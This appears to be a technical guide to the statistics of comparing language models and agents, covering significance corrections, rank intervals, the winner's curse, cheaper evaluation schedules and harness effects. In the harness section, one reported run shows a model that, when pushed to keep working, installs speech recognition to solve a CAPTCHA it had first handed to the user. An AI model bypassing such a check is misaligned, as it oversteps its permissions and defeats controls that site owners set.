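*How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measures how often a small set ranks two models in the right order. The study took published results for several hundred open models on four large benchmarks and drew subsets of 10 to 1,000 examples from each. Some subsets were random, and others came from methods that use earlier models' results to pick especially informative examples. For each subset, the study found the smallest gap between two models' full-benchmark scores at which the subset ranked pairs correctly at least 80% of the time.

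With ten examples, no method of choosing them could consistently rank models less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. On the related test MMLU, models had to be 20 points apart for ten randomly chosen examples to rank them consistently. Ranking close pairs often took as many as 250 examples. With that many, every method could rank models about 2 points apart, and random choice did about as well as the elaborate methods.

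These numbers look much better than those in the power table because the standard is lower. A subset only has to get the order right four times in five, while a significance test also has to rule out luck. The selection methods also need results from many earlier models on a large pool of examples, which a team with 50 new tasks doesn't have. The figures for random subsets are the relevant ones for such a team.

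Similar models are the hardest to rank. Among 32 models with about eight billion parameters each, 51% of the pairs differed by at most 5 points on the full MMLU-Pro, too little for any 25-example subset to rank reliably. The top model was easier to place than a mid-ranked one because it differed by more than 5 points in two thirds of its comparisons, compared with one third for the mid-ranked model. A short test can therefore identify an outstanding model but leave the order of the rest uncertain.

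### From two models to forty

Forty models form 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. If all the models were equally good, testing every pair at a 5% error rate would still produce about 39 significant differences, all of them false. The exact test would produce fewer, because its true error rate is below 5% on small sets.

The Holm correction limits the chance of making even one false claim to 5%. For $K$ pairs it works as follows:

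1. Calculate the p-value for every pair and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with $0.05/K$, the next with $0.05/(K-1)$, the next with $0.05/(K-2)$, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That pair and all the later ones remain unresolved.

The correction is valid however the comparisons depend on one another, which matters here because all the models share the same tasks. It has to cover every pair the team might have reported, even if the team tests only the pairs that look interesting, because it used the data to choose them.

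Chandrahas applied it to a published table of nine models' scores on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. After correcting for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant, though each would have been without the correction. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas couldn't compare the models question by question. A paired test might have separated more of the neighbors.

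On 50 tasks, the correction requires a far larger lead. With 780 pairs, the first threshold is 0.05/780, or 0.000064. To get below it, a model that loses no tasks to the other must win at least 15, which is a lead of 30 points. The thresholds loosen slowly as the procedure goes on. After 390 pairs have met their thresholds, a model with no losses still needs 14 wins.

A team can reduce the number of comparisons if it chooses them before seeing the scores. To find a replacement for its current model, it needs only 39 comparisons with that model, and 11 wins to none is enough to tell two models apart. Comparing every model with the top scorer doesn't qualify for this reduction, because the team identified the top scorer from the same data.

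Another option is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false claims among the claims made. It is much less strict when many differences are real. That can be acceptable for screening out weak models, where one mistake among dozens of exclusions does little harm. But its guarantee holds only under certain conditions on how the tests depend on each other, and pairs that share a model may not meet them.

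### Rank intervals and tiers for five models

A list of 780 test results is hard to use. A rank interval condenses it into the range of places that each model could plausibly hold. Suppose five models pass the following numbers of tasks out of 50: A 43, B 40, C 37, D 27 and E 17. McNemar's test on the ten pairs, sorted for the Holm correction, gives:

| Pair | Tasks won by each alone | p-value | Holm threshold | Result |
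|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and E | 27 and 1 | below 0.0001 | 0.0050 | A better |
| B and E | 24 and 1 | below 0.0001 | 0.0056 | B better |
| C and E | 21 and 1 | below 0.0001 | 0.0063 | C better |
| A and D | 17 and 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0071 | A better |
| B and D | 15 and 2 | 0.0023 | 0.0083 | B better |
| D and E | 13 and 3 | 0.021 | 0.0100 | Unresolved |
| C and D | 14 and 4 | 0.031 | – | Unresolved |
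| A and C | 8 and 2 | 0.11 | – | Unresolved |
| A and B | 6 and 3 | 0.51 | – | Unresolved |
| B and C | 7 and 4 | 0.55 | – | Unresolved |

The procedure stops at D and E. The next pair, C and D, would also have passed an uncorrected test.

A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models shown to be better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number shown to be worse. Two models are shown to be better than D and none is shown to be worse, so D could rank anywhere from third place to last place.

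| Model | Shown to be better | Shown to be worse | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | D, E | 1 to 3 |
| B | none | D, E | 1 to 3 |
| C | none | E | 1 to 4 |
| D | A, B | none | 3 to 5 |
| E | A, B, C | none | 4 to 5 |

This method gives intervals that are all correct at once with at least 95% probability. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) describes a weaker version that applies the Holm correction to only one model's comparisons at a time. On this table, the weaker version would narrow E's interval to fifth place alone and leave the others unchanged. Its guarantee suits a question about one model named in advance, but Neuhof and Benjamini warn that it isn't enough for selecting a model after ranking them all.

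Published rules for turning the intervals into tiers differ. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, put a model in the first tier if no other model is shown to be better. Each remaining model goes one tier below the lowest-placed model shown to beat it. Here, that puts A, B and C in the first tier and D and E in the second. *SOTA or Luck?* goes down the ranking and keeps adding models to a tier as long as all their intervals share at least one place. That rule would also put D in the first tier, because A, B, C and D could each be third, even though the tests clearly show that A and B are better than D.

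The first rule is more useful for choosing which models to try in several harnesses. It excludes a model only when the data show that some other candidate is better, and it never puts two models in the same tier if the tests have found a difference between them. But a top-tier model hasn't necessarily been shown to beat every model below it. For example, the order of C and D is unresolved, though they are in different tiers. The choice within a tier has to be based on price, speed or further testing.

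### Rank intervals on real leaderboards

Even very large comparisons leave wide intervals around the ranks of models in the middle. Neuhof and Benjamini analyzed votes from Chatbot Arena for 45 models with more than 2,000 comparisons each. Gemini 2.5 Pro was alone in first place. Each of the next six could be anywhere from second to seventh or eighth, and the model listed fourteenth could be anywhere from ninth to twentieth. On MMLU's abstract algebra questions, the intervals of 15 models overlapped almost completely, with no detectable difference between them.

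Neuhof and Benjamini also tested the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the tasks, ranks the models each time and reports the range of ranks. When their simulations included models of exactly equal ability, these intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time on average, compared with 98% for the Holm-based intervals. If one of two equal models happens to score higher in the original data, it tends to rank higher in the resamples too. *SOTA or Luck?* uses a modified bootstrap that draws fewer tasks than the set contains, which addresses this problem in large sets. The paper found several models in the top tier on 12 of 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the top tier contained 13 of the 173 models.

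The intervals also depend on what the team treats as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects, using 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they counted every combination of question and wording as a separate observation, each model had one definite rank. When they averaged within subjects and counted each subject once, the intervals widened, and three models could each have been fourth. Average scores were the same in both analyses. The first analysis describes only the questions and wordings used, while the second also allows for new subjects.

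As with a single score, a team with repeated runs should average them within each task before comparing models. If it wants conclusions about kinds of work outside its set, the unit of analysis should be the task family rather than the individual task. The 50 tasks then count as only a handful of families, which is too few to support any ranking.

### Adding a model or looking again

New models appear every few weeks, and adding a forty-first to the table creates 40 new pairs. If a team recalculates the table after each release, with a fresh Holm correction at 5%, each version has up to a 5% chance of containing a false claim. Over ten independent tables, the chance of at least one false claim could reach 40%. Successive tables share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but the 5% limit no longer applies to the whole series.

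The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% in advance. The team could allow 2.5% for the first 40 models and 0.25% for each of the next ten, leave the earlier conclusions alone, and correct only for the new model's comparisons. On a small set, this barely changes the margin needed. A model with no losses against another would need 16 wins instead of 15 in the first table, and 15 or 16 in comparisons with a new model.

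Checking the scores while runs are still coming in causes a similar problem, especially if the team stops as soon as a lead looks convincing. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models on 2,000 questions and checked the ranking 200 times as the results came in. Rank intervals based on Holm's correction and the exact McNemar test were wrong at some point in 30% of the simulations, and those based on a normal approximation in 51%. With only one check, planned in advance, the error rates were 3.3% and 3.6%.

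Anytime-valid methods let you check the results any number of times. In Khosravi and Huo's version, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the current wealth that model A will outscore model B on the next task. On pass/fail tasks drawn from a larger population, the wealth is multiplied by $1+\lambda$ if only A passes and by $1-\lambda$ if only B passes, and otherwise stays the same. If A is no better than B, the bets are fair or unfavorable, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. Reaching $20 at any point is therefore evidence at the 5% level that A is better. The full method averages over several betting fractions, then combines the evidence for all pairs. In the simulation above, it was wrong in 1.6% of cases.

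This protection makes it harder to tell models apart on a small set. When comparing just two models with the method's default bets, one must win on 13 tasks and lose on none, compared with six wins and no losses for the ordinary test. With a plain correction for 40 models, the required wins rise to 30 for this method and 15 for the ordinary test. The full method can do somewhat better by using indirect evidence from other models, but 50 tasks will rarely be enough.

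This drawback is much smaller on large benchmarks. Khosravi and Huo tested their method on the top 20 models on six public benchmarks. At a planned look halfway through, it had established about as many differences as the strongest ordinary method, or more, on five benchmarks and was 4 percentage points behind on the sixth. The share of true differences it had established by then ranged from 50% on MMLU to zero on ARC-Challenge, a science test. Stopping early can also save money. Establishing whether each of 395 models belonged in the top three took only 6.2% of the full MMLU evaluation, because most models could be dropped quickly.

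*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents another anytime-valid method, for repeated runs of a fixed benchmark. In nine of 20 runs on the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K, the ranking of ten models differed from the ranking over all 20 runs. All the changes were among three close models. After two full runs, the method had established the order of 41 of the 45 pairs of models. These conclusions don't extend to questions outside GSM8K.

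Khosravi and Huo's method requires the list of models to be fixed before the data come in, so it doesn't cover models added later. For those, they suggest dividing the error allowance in advance, as above, or using methods designed for hypotheses that arrive over time. A team with a few dozen tasks does best to fix the number of tasks and runs beforehand, test the differences once when all the runs are finished, and reserve part of its error allowance for models it expects to add later.

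## Why the top score is too high, and how to retest the leaders

The top model's score tends to exceed its true ability, because good luck helps a model come first. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If the team instead names a model in advance, that model's score is right on average, because good and bad luck are equally likely. The winner's curse occurs even when the tasks are sound and the grades are correct.

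### Forty equal models

Suppose that all 40 models have a true ability of 70% and that their errors are independent. On 50 tasks with one run each, model $j$ scores $x_j = 70 + 6.5\,z_j$, where $z_j$ is its luck in standard errors. If luck follows a normal distribution, the largest of 40 draws averages 2.16, so the expected top score is

$$\mathrm{E}\left[\max_j x_j\right] = 70 + 2.16 \times 6.5 \approx 84$$

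The winner looks 14 points better than it is, although the models are identical. (An exact calculation for pass/fail tasks gives 83%, because a score has less room above 70% than below it.) The excess grows slowly with the number of models:

| Equal models compared | Expected excess of the top score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 points |
| 5 | 7.5 points |
| 10 | 10.0 points |
| 20 | 12.1 points |
| 40 | 14.0 points |
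| 100 | 16.3 points |

In practice the errors aren't independent, because all the models attempt the same tasks. An unusually easy set raises every score together, so it doesn't affect which model wins. Only the error specific to each model does, and its standard deviation is $6.5\sqrt{1-\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the models' errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the excess falls from 14 points to $2.16 \times 6.5 \times \sqrt{0.5}$, or about 10. That correlation is realistic, because the two models in the earlier paired comparison had one of about 0.45.

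### Forty models of different ability

Now suppose the true abilities vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points, so most are between 60% and 80%. If the errors are independent, the variances of ability and luck add, and the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5^2+6.5^2}$, or 8.2 points. The expected top score is then $70 + 2.16 \times 8.2$, or about 88%.

Ability contributes 25 of the total variance of 67, or 37%, so on average only 37% of that 18-point lead over the mean is real, and the winner's true ability is near 77%. The winner's score is 11 points too high instead of 14 because real differences now decide part of the ranking. The best of the 40 models has a true ability of about 81%, so the winner is often a different model. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the winner scores about 85% and has a true ability near 78%.

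How much the top score overstates a model's true performance depends on how large the gaps between the leading models are relative to the noise. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) makes this point and notes that, contrary to common belief, large samples can have the problem too. However many tasks an eval set has, some models can be so close that luck determines which scores highest. If one model is far ahead, luck hardly affects which model wins, and the winner's score needs almost no correction.

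Bad luck also tends to make the lowest scores too low. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) notes that league tables understate the performance of the units they rank low. A model with a very poor score is probably somewhat better than it looks, but usually not by enough to make it a finalist.

### Shrinking the scores toward the mean

The calculation that turned 88% into 77% works for any model in the table. Let $\mu$ be the average ability, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of true abilities and $x$ a model's score. The best estimate of the model's ability is

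$$\hat{\theta} = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\mathrm{SE}^2}\,(x-\mu)$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every score toward the mean. If the assumptions hold, the winner's score needs no further correction. The formula already gives the expected ability of a model that scored 88%, and knowing that 88% was the highest score doesn't change that estimate.

The result depends heavily on the assumed spread $\sigma$. For a score of 88%, a mean of 70% and a standard error of 6.5 points, the estimates are:

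| Assumed standard deviation of true ability | Estimated ability of the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 72% |
| 5 points | 77% |
| 8 points | 81% |
| 10 points | 83% |

The team can estimate the spread of ability from its own table by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the scores and taking the square root. Here that is √(67 − 42) = 5 points. If the models' errors are correlated, the team should subtract only the part of the error variance that is specific to each model, which is half the average squared standard error of the paired differences. With only 40 scores, the estimate is imprecise. A 95% interval for the true variance of the scores runs from roughly 45 to 110, so the spread of ability could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 8.3 points, and the winner's estimated ability could be anywhere from 71% to 81%.

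The formula also assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution. Andrews and colleagues tested this assumption on estimates of economic mobility in US neighborhoods, where the normal curve fits imperfectly. Shrinkage reduced the winner's curse but didn't remove it. In simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the city. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), an Amazon paper on product experiments, finds that shrinkage solves the problem when the assumed distribution is correct.

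A table of language models can easily violate the assumption. If it contains 30 small, cheap models and ten leading ones, the overall spread is large, so the formula shrinks the scores very little, even though the ten leaders may be close together. It is better to group the models this way before seeing the scores and shrink each score toward its group's mean. But a group of ten gives an even rougher estimate of the spread, so the team should report the result for two or three plausible values of the spread.

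### Estimating the excess by resampling

*SOTA or Luck?* estimates the excess without assuming any particular distribution of ability. It imitates the selection many times on the existing results:

1. Draw $m$ tasks at random from the $N$ in the set, with replacement, and keep all the models' results on each drawn task together. The paper uses $m = N^{0.9}$ rounded down, which is 33 for a set of 50.
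2. Find the winner on the drawn tasks, and subtract its score on the full set from its score on the drawn tasks.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by $\sqrt{m/N}$, because a smaller sample is noisier and exaggerates the excess.

With $B$ repetitions, and $w(b)$ for the winner of repetition $b$, the correction is

$$\hat{b} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}\;\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(x^{(b)}_{w(b)}-x_{w(b)}\right)$$

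Here $x^{(b)}$ is a score on the drawn tasks and $x$ is a score on the full set. The ordinary bootstrap would underestimate the excess because models that were lucky in the original table keep getting the top score in its resamples. Its rank intervals were unreliable for the same reason. Keeping all the models' results on each task together preserves the correlation between the models.

On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries and 500 tasks, the correction lowers the two tied leaders' scores by 0.9 points, from 79.2% to 78.3%. That is small compared with the excess on 50 tasks, but it matters for claims of a new record, because seven of the top score's 13 increases in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. The top tier of 13 entries mentioned earlier is based on rank intervals that cover only 80% of the resampled ranks. With 95% intervals, the tier grows to 24 entries.

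Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven of them. The smallest correction was on WildBench, which has 988 prompts, and the two largest were on the sets with 50 tasks. The leader's score fell from 86.8% to 82.9% on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which compared 81 models, and from 69.0% to 65.9% on the airline tasks of Tau2-Bench, which compared seven.

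To check the method, the paper randomly split each benchmark in half 200 times, chose the winner on one half and scored it on the other, where luck from the first half could not help. Before the correction, the winner's score on the first half was too high by an average of 2.38 points across the 14 benchmarks. The correction reduced the average error to 0.73 points. In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, where the true abilities were known, the correction cut the winner's average excess from 1.41 points to 0.21, while the ordinary bootstrap left 0.46 and a shrinkage method left 1.10. The shrinkage method did not account for the correlation between models, and the wide spread of the 173 entries probably made it shrink the close leaders too little.

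The theory behind the correction assumes many tasks, drawn at random from a larger population, and models that form groups of equal ability with clear gaps between them. An eval of 50 tasks that a team chose itself meets none of these assumptions. The split-half test cut the two smallest benchmarks to 25 tasks, and its results there show how large the errors can be. On the airline tasks, the true excess averaged 4.4 points and the method subtracted 5.9. On the LiveBench tasks, the excess averaged 7.8 points and the method subtracted 4.6. The choice of $m$ also matters more on a small set. For the full set of airline tasks, the correction rises from 3.1 points to 6.1 as $m$ falls from 33 to 4.

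The method can also correct a score that needs no correction. When two models are 10 points apart on 500 tasks, the true excess is below 0.01 points, but the method subtracts 0.18 on average. On a few dozen tasks, the correction is useful as a rough estimate of the excess, perhaps "3 to 6 points", and a team shouldn't quote it to a decimal place. The resampling also has to include every attempt that could have won. If the team tried three prompts for each model and kept only the best score, the correction will be too small, because the discarded attempts are missing from the table.

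A team can get a similar estimate from the split-half test by splitting its 50 tasks in half a few hundred times, averaging how far the winner on one half drops on the other, and multiplying by $\sqrt{1/2}$ to convert from 25 tasks to 50. In the paper's simulation, this left an average error of only 0.06 points, but the correction varied more across simulated benchmarks.

### Intervals for a model that won

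An ordinary 95% interval around the top score is centered too high, so it misses the true ability more than 5% of the time. Andrews and colleagues correct it by taking the victory into account. Suppose the winner has 88% and the runner-up 84%. The first model could only win with a score above 84%, so the method uses only the part of the normal curve above that point. It then looks for the true abilities that make a score of 88% unsurprising among winning scores. With a standard error of 6.5 points for every model and independent errors, the results are:

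| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate for the winner | Corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 83% | 48% to 100% |
| 76% | 88% | 72% to 100% |

The corrected interval is close to the ordinary one (75% to 100%) when the runner-up is far behind, but its lower end drops to 48% when the runner-up is close, because a weak model that wins by luck usually wins narrowly.

To avoid such wide intervals, Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid method. It first computes an interval wide enough to cover all 40 models at once with 99.5% probability, then keeps the corrected interval within it. In the example with the close runner-up, this would keep the lower end at about 63% or higher. In their neighborhood data, the ordinary intervals averaged 1.1 percentile points in width, the hybrid intervals 3.6 and the fully conditional ones 21.5.

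The fully conditional interval is wider than the hybrid interval but has a stronger guarantee. For each model, it contains the true score in at least 95% of the comparisons that model wins. The hybrid interval contains the winner's true score at least 95% of the time across all comparisons, which is enough for a team choosing one model for its own use. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) extends the stronger guarantee to several winners at once, which would suit a claim about each of five finalists.

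Zrnic and Fithian (2024) propose another interval, the zoom correction, in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*. It is valid however the models' errors depend on one another and doesn't require a normal distribution. It also starts from an interval that covers all the models at once, then narrows it by ignoring models too far behind to be plausible winners. If one model is far enough ahead, the result is the ordinary interval.

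On 50 tasks, the zoom correction would help very little. An interval covering 40 independent models at once has a margin of about 3.2 standard errors, or 21 points, on each side, so for a score of 88% it runs from 67% to 100%. A model drops out of the correction only if its assumed true ability is more than twice that margin, or 42 points, below the best, and few candidates in a serious comparison are that far behind. The interval would be much more informative with 500 tasks.

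### Fresh tasks for the finalists

Testing the winner on new tasks, the confirmation set, removes the bias because luck on the screening tasks doesn't carry over. It requires no assumption about how much the models differ in ability. If the winner's true ability is 77%, it will score 77% on average on the confirmation set, provided the new tasks resemble the old ones.

Holding back 25 of 75 tasks makes the screening slightly less accurate. With a spread of 5 points and independent errors, the winner of a 50-task screening has an average true ability of 76.6%, compared with 77.4% when all 75 tasks are used. The loss can be larger when half the data is held back. Andrews and colleagues simulated choosing the best site in a job-training program, and selecting on half the data lowered the chosen site's true benefit by more than a quarter.

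The larger drawback is noise. For a model with a true ability of 77%, 25 tasks with one run each give a standard error of 8.4 points. Six runs per task would reduce it to about 6.6. The shrunken estimate from the screening has a standard error of only 4 points if the assumed spread is right, but the confirmation score is still worth having because it would reveal a mistake in that assumption. A reasonable plan is to shrink the scores in the screening table and use the confirmation score to check the figure the team will quote. If no fresh tasks are available, a hybrid interval is the safest substitute.

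The team should choose a harness before opening the confirmation set, because that choice also inflates the winner's score. Before opening the set, it should also record which configuration it prefers and what result would change its mind. Otherwise it will be tempted to pick the finalist with the best confirmation score, which would again be inflated by the winner's curse. With five equal finalists on 25 tasks, the best confirmation score is too high by about 10 points if the errors are independent, or 7 if their correlation is 0.5.

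Prompts should also be tuned and scored on separate tasks. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a team reports the best prompt's score on the same tasks it used to find that prompt. In tests with eleven open models on MMLU-Pro, correcting for the search could change whether the tuned prompt appeared better than the default. The paper's method fixes a shortlist of prompts, then repeatedly splits a separate set of tasks in two. In each split, one part sets each prompt's weight and the other measures the result. The average over the splits is a score for the whole procedure of choosing a prompt, not for any one prompt.

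A finalist can do much worse on fresh tasks for reasons other than luck. In the job-training program, one of 13 sites raised earnings by more than $6,500, but when the government tried to copy it at 12 other sites, average earnings there fell by $1,135, a result consistent with no effect. Andrews and colleagues found that the winner's curse could not explain the failure, because the original site had been so far ahead that their correction changed its estimate by at most $3. If a model leads the screening by 20 points and then does much worse on the confirmation set, the team should look for another cause, such as a different mix of tasks or a change at the provider.

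### Rerunning the same tasks

Rerunning the finalists on the screening tasks takes less work than writing new ones, but it removes only part of the bias. The winner's score was too high both because it passed some tasks that it would often fail and because the set happened to contain tasks that suit it. Replacing the old results with new runs corrects for the lucky passes, but not for the choice of tasks.

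With the variances used earlier, 0.08 within tasks and 0.13 between them, randomness between runs accounts for 38% of the variance of a score. If 40 equally good models have independent errors, the winner's expected score falls from 84% in the screening to about 79% in the rerun, which is still 9 points too high. Rerunning removes more of the excess when the same tasks are hard for all the models, because most of the luck from the choice of tasks is then shared and doesn't affect which model wins. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the winner's expected score falls from 80% to about 72%, which is only about 2 points too high.

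The estimate must use only the new runs. Averaging one new run with the original keeps half of the luck the rerun was meant to remove. If the 50 tasks are the same jobs the company repeats every month, a model that suits them has a real advantage, so new runs remove all of the bias.

### Dropping weak models early

If you test every model on every task, you spend as much on the worst model as on the best. Agents can be expensive to evaluate. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) cites up to $2,829 for a single evaluation on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, and about $40,000 for comparing nine models on nine benchmarks. Successive halving saves money by testing all the models on a few tasks, dropping the worse half, testing the rest on more tasks, and so on.

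The textbook version spends the same amount in each round. With 400 runs per round, 40 models would get ten tasks each and the surviving 20 models would get 20 more. But ten tasks are very few. If the correlation between errors is 0.5, a model that is 10 points better than the average lands in the bottom half about one time in six. With 20 tasks, this happens about one time in twelve, so a team with a small set should spend more on the first round. The following schedule uses the 2,000 runs that a full table of 40 models and 50 tasks would cost:

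| Round | Models | Work for each model | Runs | Models kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Tasks 1 to 20, once | 800 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | Tasks 21 to 35, once | 300 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | Tasks 36 to 50, once | 150 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | All 50 tasks, three more times | 750 | 5 |

After each round, the team ranks the remaining models on all the tasks they have taken so far. The first three rounds take 1,250 runs instead of 2,000, but the risk of losing a good model is slightly higher. If abilities have a spread of 5 points, a model 10 points above the average reaches the top five about 68% of the time with the full table and about 65% with this schedule.

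The 750 saved runs are enough for the fourth round, which gives each finalist a new average over three runs, unaffected by luck in its first run. The team could instead keep them to run five configurations six times on each of 25 confirmation tasks later.

Tasks should be in random order within each family, and the first 20 should include every family. If the first block contains only database work, the schedule will drop models that are weak at databases but good at everything else. All surviving models should take the same tasks so the comparisons stay paired. If several models tie at the cutoff, keeping them all is better than choosing among them at random.

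A dropped model's partial score shouldn't be reported as its ability, because models are more likely to be dropped when bad luck lowers their scores. The winner's score is still too high, so the schedule doesn't replace the confirmation set.

### Adaptive methods from 2026

More elaborate methods decide after every few runs which model to test next. Researchers call these bandit methods, after the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. A common one, UCB-E, adds a margin to each model's average score, and the margin shrinks as that model's results come in. The method always tests the model with the highest total next, so it spends most of its runs on models with high average scores or few results.

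Tolochinsky and colleagues add predicted scores to this method. Their program, PULSE, learns from earlier models' results which tasks have correlated results, predicts the missing results, and uses the real ones to correct the predictions' bias. On six benchmarks, it needed up to 46% fewer model calls than UCB-E to find the best model 95% of the time. However, PULSE needs other models' results on the same tasks to start, and a team that has just written its tasks has none.

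Most methods also ignore differences in price between models. Xie, He and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, give each model an index that is higher if the model looks promising, its ability is uncertain, or it is cheap to run. The method updates its estimates with the same shrinkage formula as above and can recommend a model at any time, ranking the candidates by estimated score minus one standard deviation. On four public benchmarks, it often found a model almost as good as the best for 1% to 2% of the cost of a full evaluation. Its stopping rule usually ended the evaluation at 1% to 10% of that cost.

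Savings of this size aren't possible on a small set. One percent of a table with 40 models and 50 tasks is 20 runs, too few to test each model once. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) reports an 80% saving on a leaderboard of models that read images, but testing could stop once the confidence interval was 2.5 points wide, a precision that a set of 50 tasks never reaches.

Simple elimination is a better fit, especially if it uses paired results. *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* (Lyu, Nejma and colleagues, 2026) starts from a method that drops one model at a time, and compares the remaining models on the same questions. The resulting method has a stronger guarantee when the models' answers are more alike. It had the lowest average error rate of those tested across 15 benchmarks, and it has no settings to tune. Successive halving has also done well in a related problem. *Effective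 LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) used it to choose among adapters, small add-ons that specialize a language model, with up to 200 examples per task. Successive halving chose about as well as an approach that tested every adapter equally, with far fewer evaluations.

*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) describes a method without fixed rounds that drops a model once statistical tests show it is worse than others. On 50 tasks, such tests would remove the weakest models early and then almost no others, because the differences between most pairs would never reach significance. A fixed schedule drops half of the models even when the evidence against some of them is inconclusive, which is reasonable when the team only needs a shortlist.

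If grading costs more than running the models, the team can run every model on every task and grade only some of the answers. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026) starts by grading the questions on which the models agree least, then moves to those that best separate the leading models. Across 23 datasets, its method identified the best model with 15% to 82% fewer graded questions than the strongest competing method. A model's plain average on those questions isn't an estimate of its ability, because the method chose questions on which the models disagree. A team that picks its finalists this way still needs to grade a random sample, or the whole confirmation set, to measure how good they are.

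## How the harness changes scores and the order of the models

The finalists were chosen for their scores in the screening harness. Their scores will change in another harness, and their order may change too. Some researchers report that the harness matters more than the model, while others report that changing the harness has little more effect than rerunning the same tasks.

### How a harness can make a run fail

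Li and colleagues compared five models in four harnesses and published the records, or trajectories, of 6,204 runs. They also read pairs of runs in which the same model attempted the same task in two harnesses, and traced many of the differences to a few design choices.

A model can use a tool only in the format that the harness defines. In OpenHands, an open-source harness, Kimi K3 often sent file edits without the required content. OpenHands stops a run when the model repeats the same failing action. This rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them because of Kimi's malformed edits, and only one of the stopped runs scored above zero. On a task to fix a payments pipeline, Kimi finished its design, then sent the same malformed edit four times, and OpenHands ended the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in Pi and in openJiuwen, an agent framework with separate tools for writing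 and editing files.

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in *Harness-Bench*. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65 out of 100 in OpenCode and 26 in Goose, another open-source harness. In 261 Goose runs they inspected, Qwen called unavailable tools 69 times, almost always to read a file. Goose has no file-reading tool, so other models read text files through its shell. The bad calls affected only 33 tasks, so they can't explain the whole gap. In some other runs, Qwen made the key decisions but never wrote the plan or the files.

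Errors do little harm if the model finds out about them. Li and colleagues classified 192 failure signals in ten pairs of runs. The models responded unprompted in 180 cases, usually by diagnosing or patching the fault, and this worked 116 times out of 133. The most important factor was usually whether the harness reported the failure to the model in a usable form.

Pi's shell, for example, has no default time limit. If a command never finishes, the model receives nothing and the run stalls until the task's deadline, as happened in 34 runs. In one, Kimi had to move a text box in an image and started the image editor GIMP with a script that lacked the command to quit. The call never returned, and the run ended after 40 minutes with no output file. Kimi made the same mistake in openJiuwen, but there the shell reported a timeout after 300 seconds. Kimi diagnosed the missing command, found that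 GIMP had already written the image, checked it and passed. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limit on more than half of its shell calls in Pi, which may be one reason it scored well there.

When a harness shortens a long history, it can remove something the model still needs. Yao and colleagues inspected 237 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the harness Nanobot. In 38 of them, Nanobot replaced the results of tool calls with a short notice before the model had seen them. In one run, the model kept rereading small pieces of source code and didn't edit any code until its 46th request. Other harnesses don't shorten the history. With mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a shell, the run ends when the history no longer fits in the context window.

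Harnesses also differ in how they handle an answer that reaches the output limit. Pi ends the run, while openJiuwen keeps the model's partial reasoning and asks it to continue. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them scored above zero.

Continuing can also raise a score when many companies would prefer that the model stop. In one task, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out, and asked the user to solve it. Pi and DeepSeek Harness ended the run with a score of zero. openJiuwen sent a standard message to keep working. After the second such message, the model installed speech recognition software, solved the audio version of the CAPTCHA and completed the task.

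A harness can't supply an ability that the model lacks. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested four models in five harnesses on the conduct rules of a simulated bank. One harness had a second copy of the model review every action, which cut rule violations from 9.6% to 6.4%. The review made no difference on a loan cancellation rule that required counting the days since the customer signed. The models handled 67% to 71% of those cases correctly in every harness, and the reviewer probably miscounted too.

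### Main effects and interaction

Some of these design choices affect every model, and others affect only models with a particular habit. To separate the two, write the score of model $m$ in harness $h$ as

$$y_{mh} = \mu + a_m + b_h + c_{mh}$$

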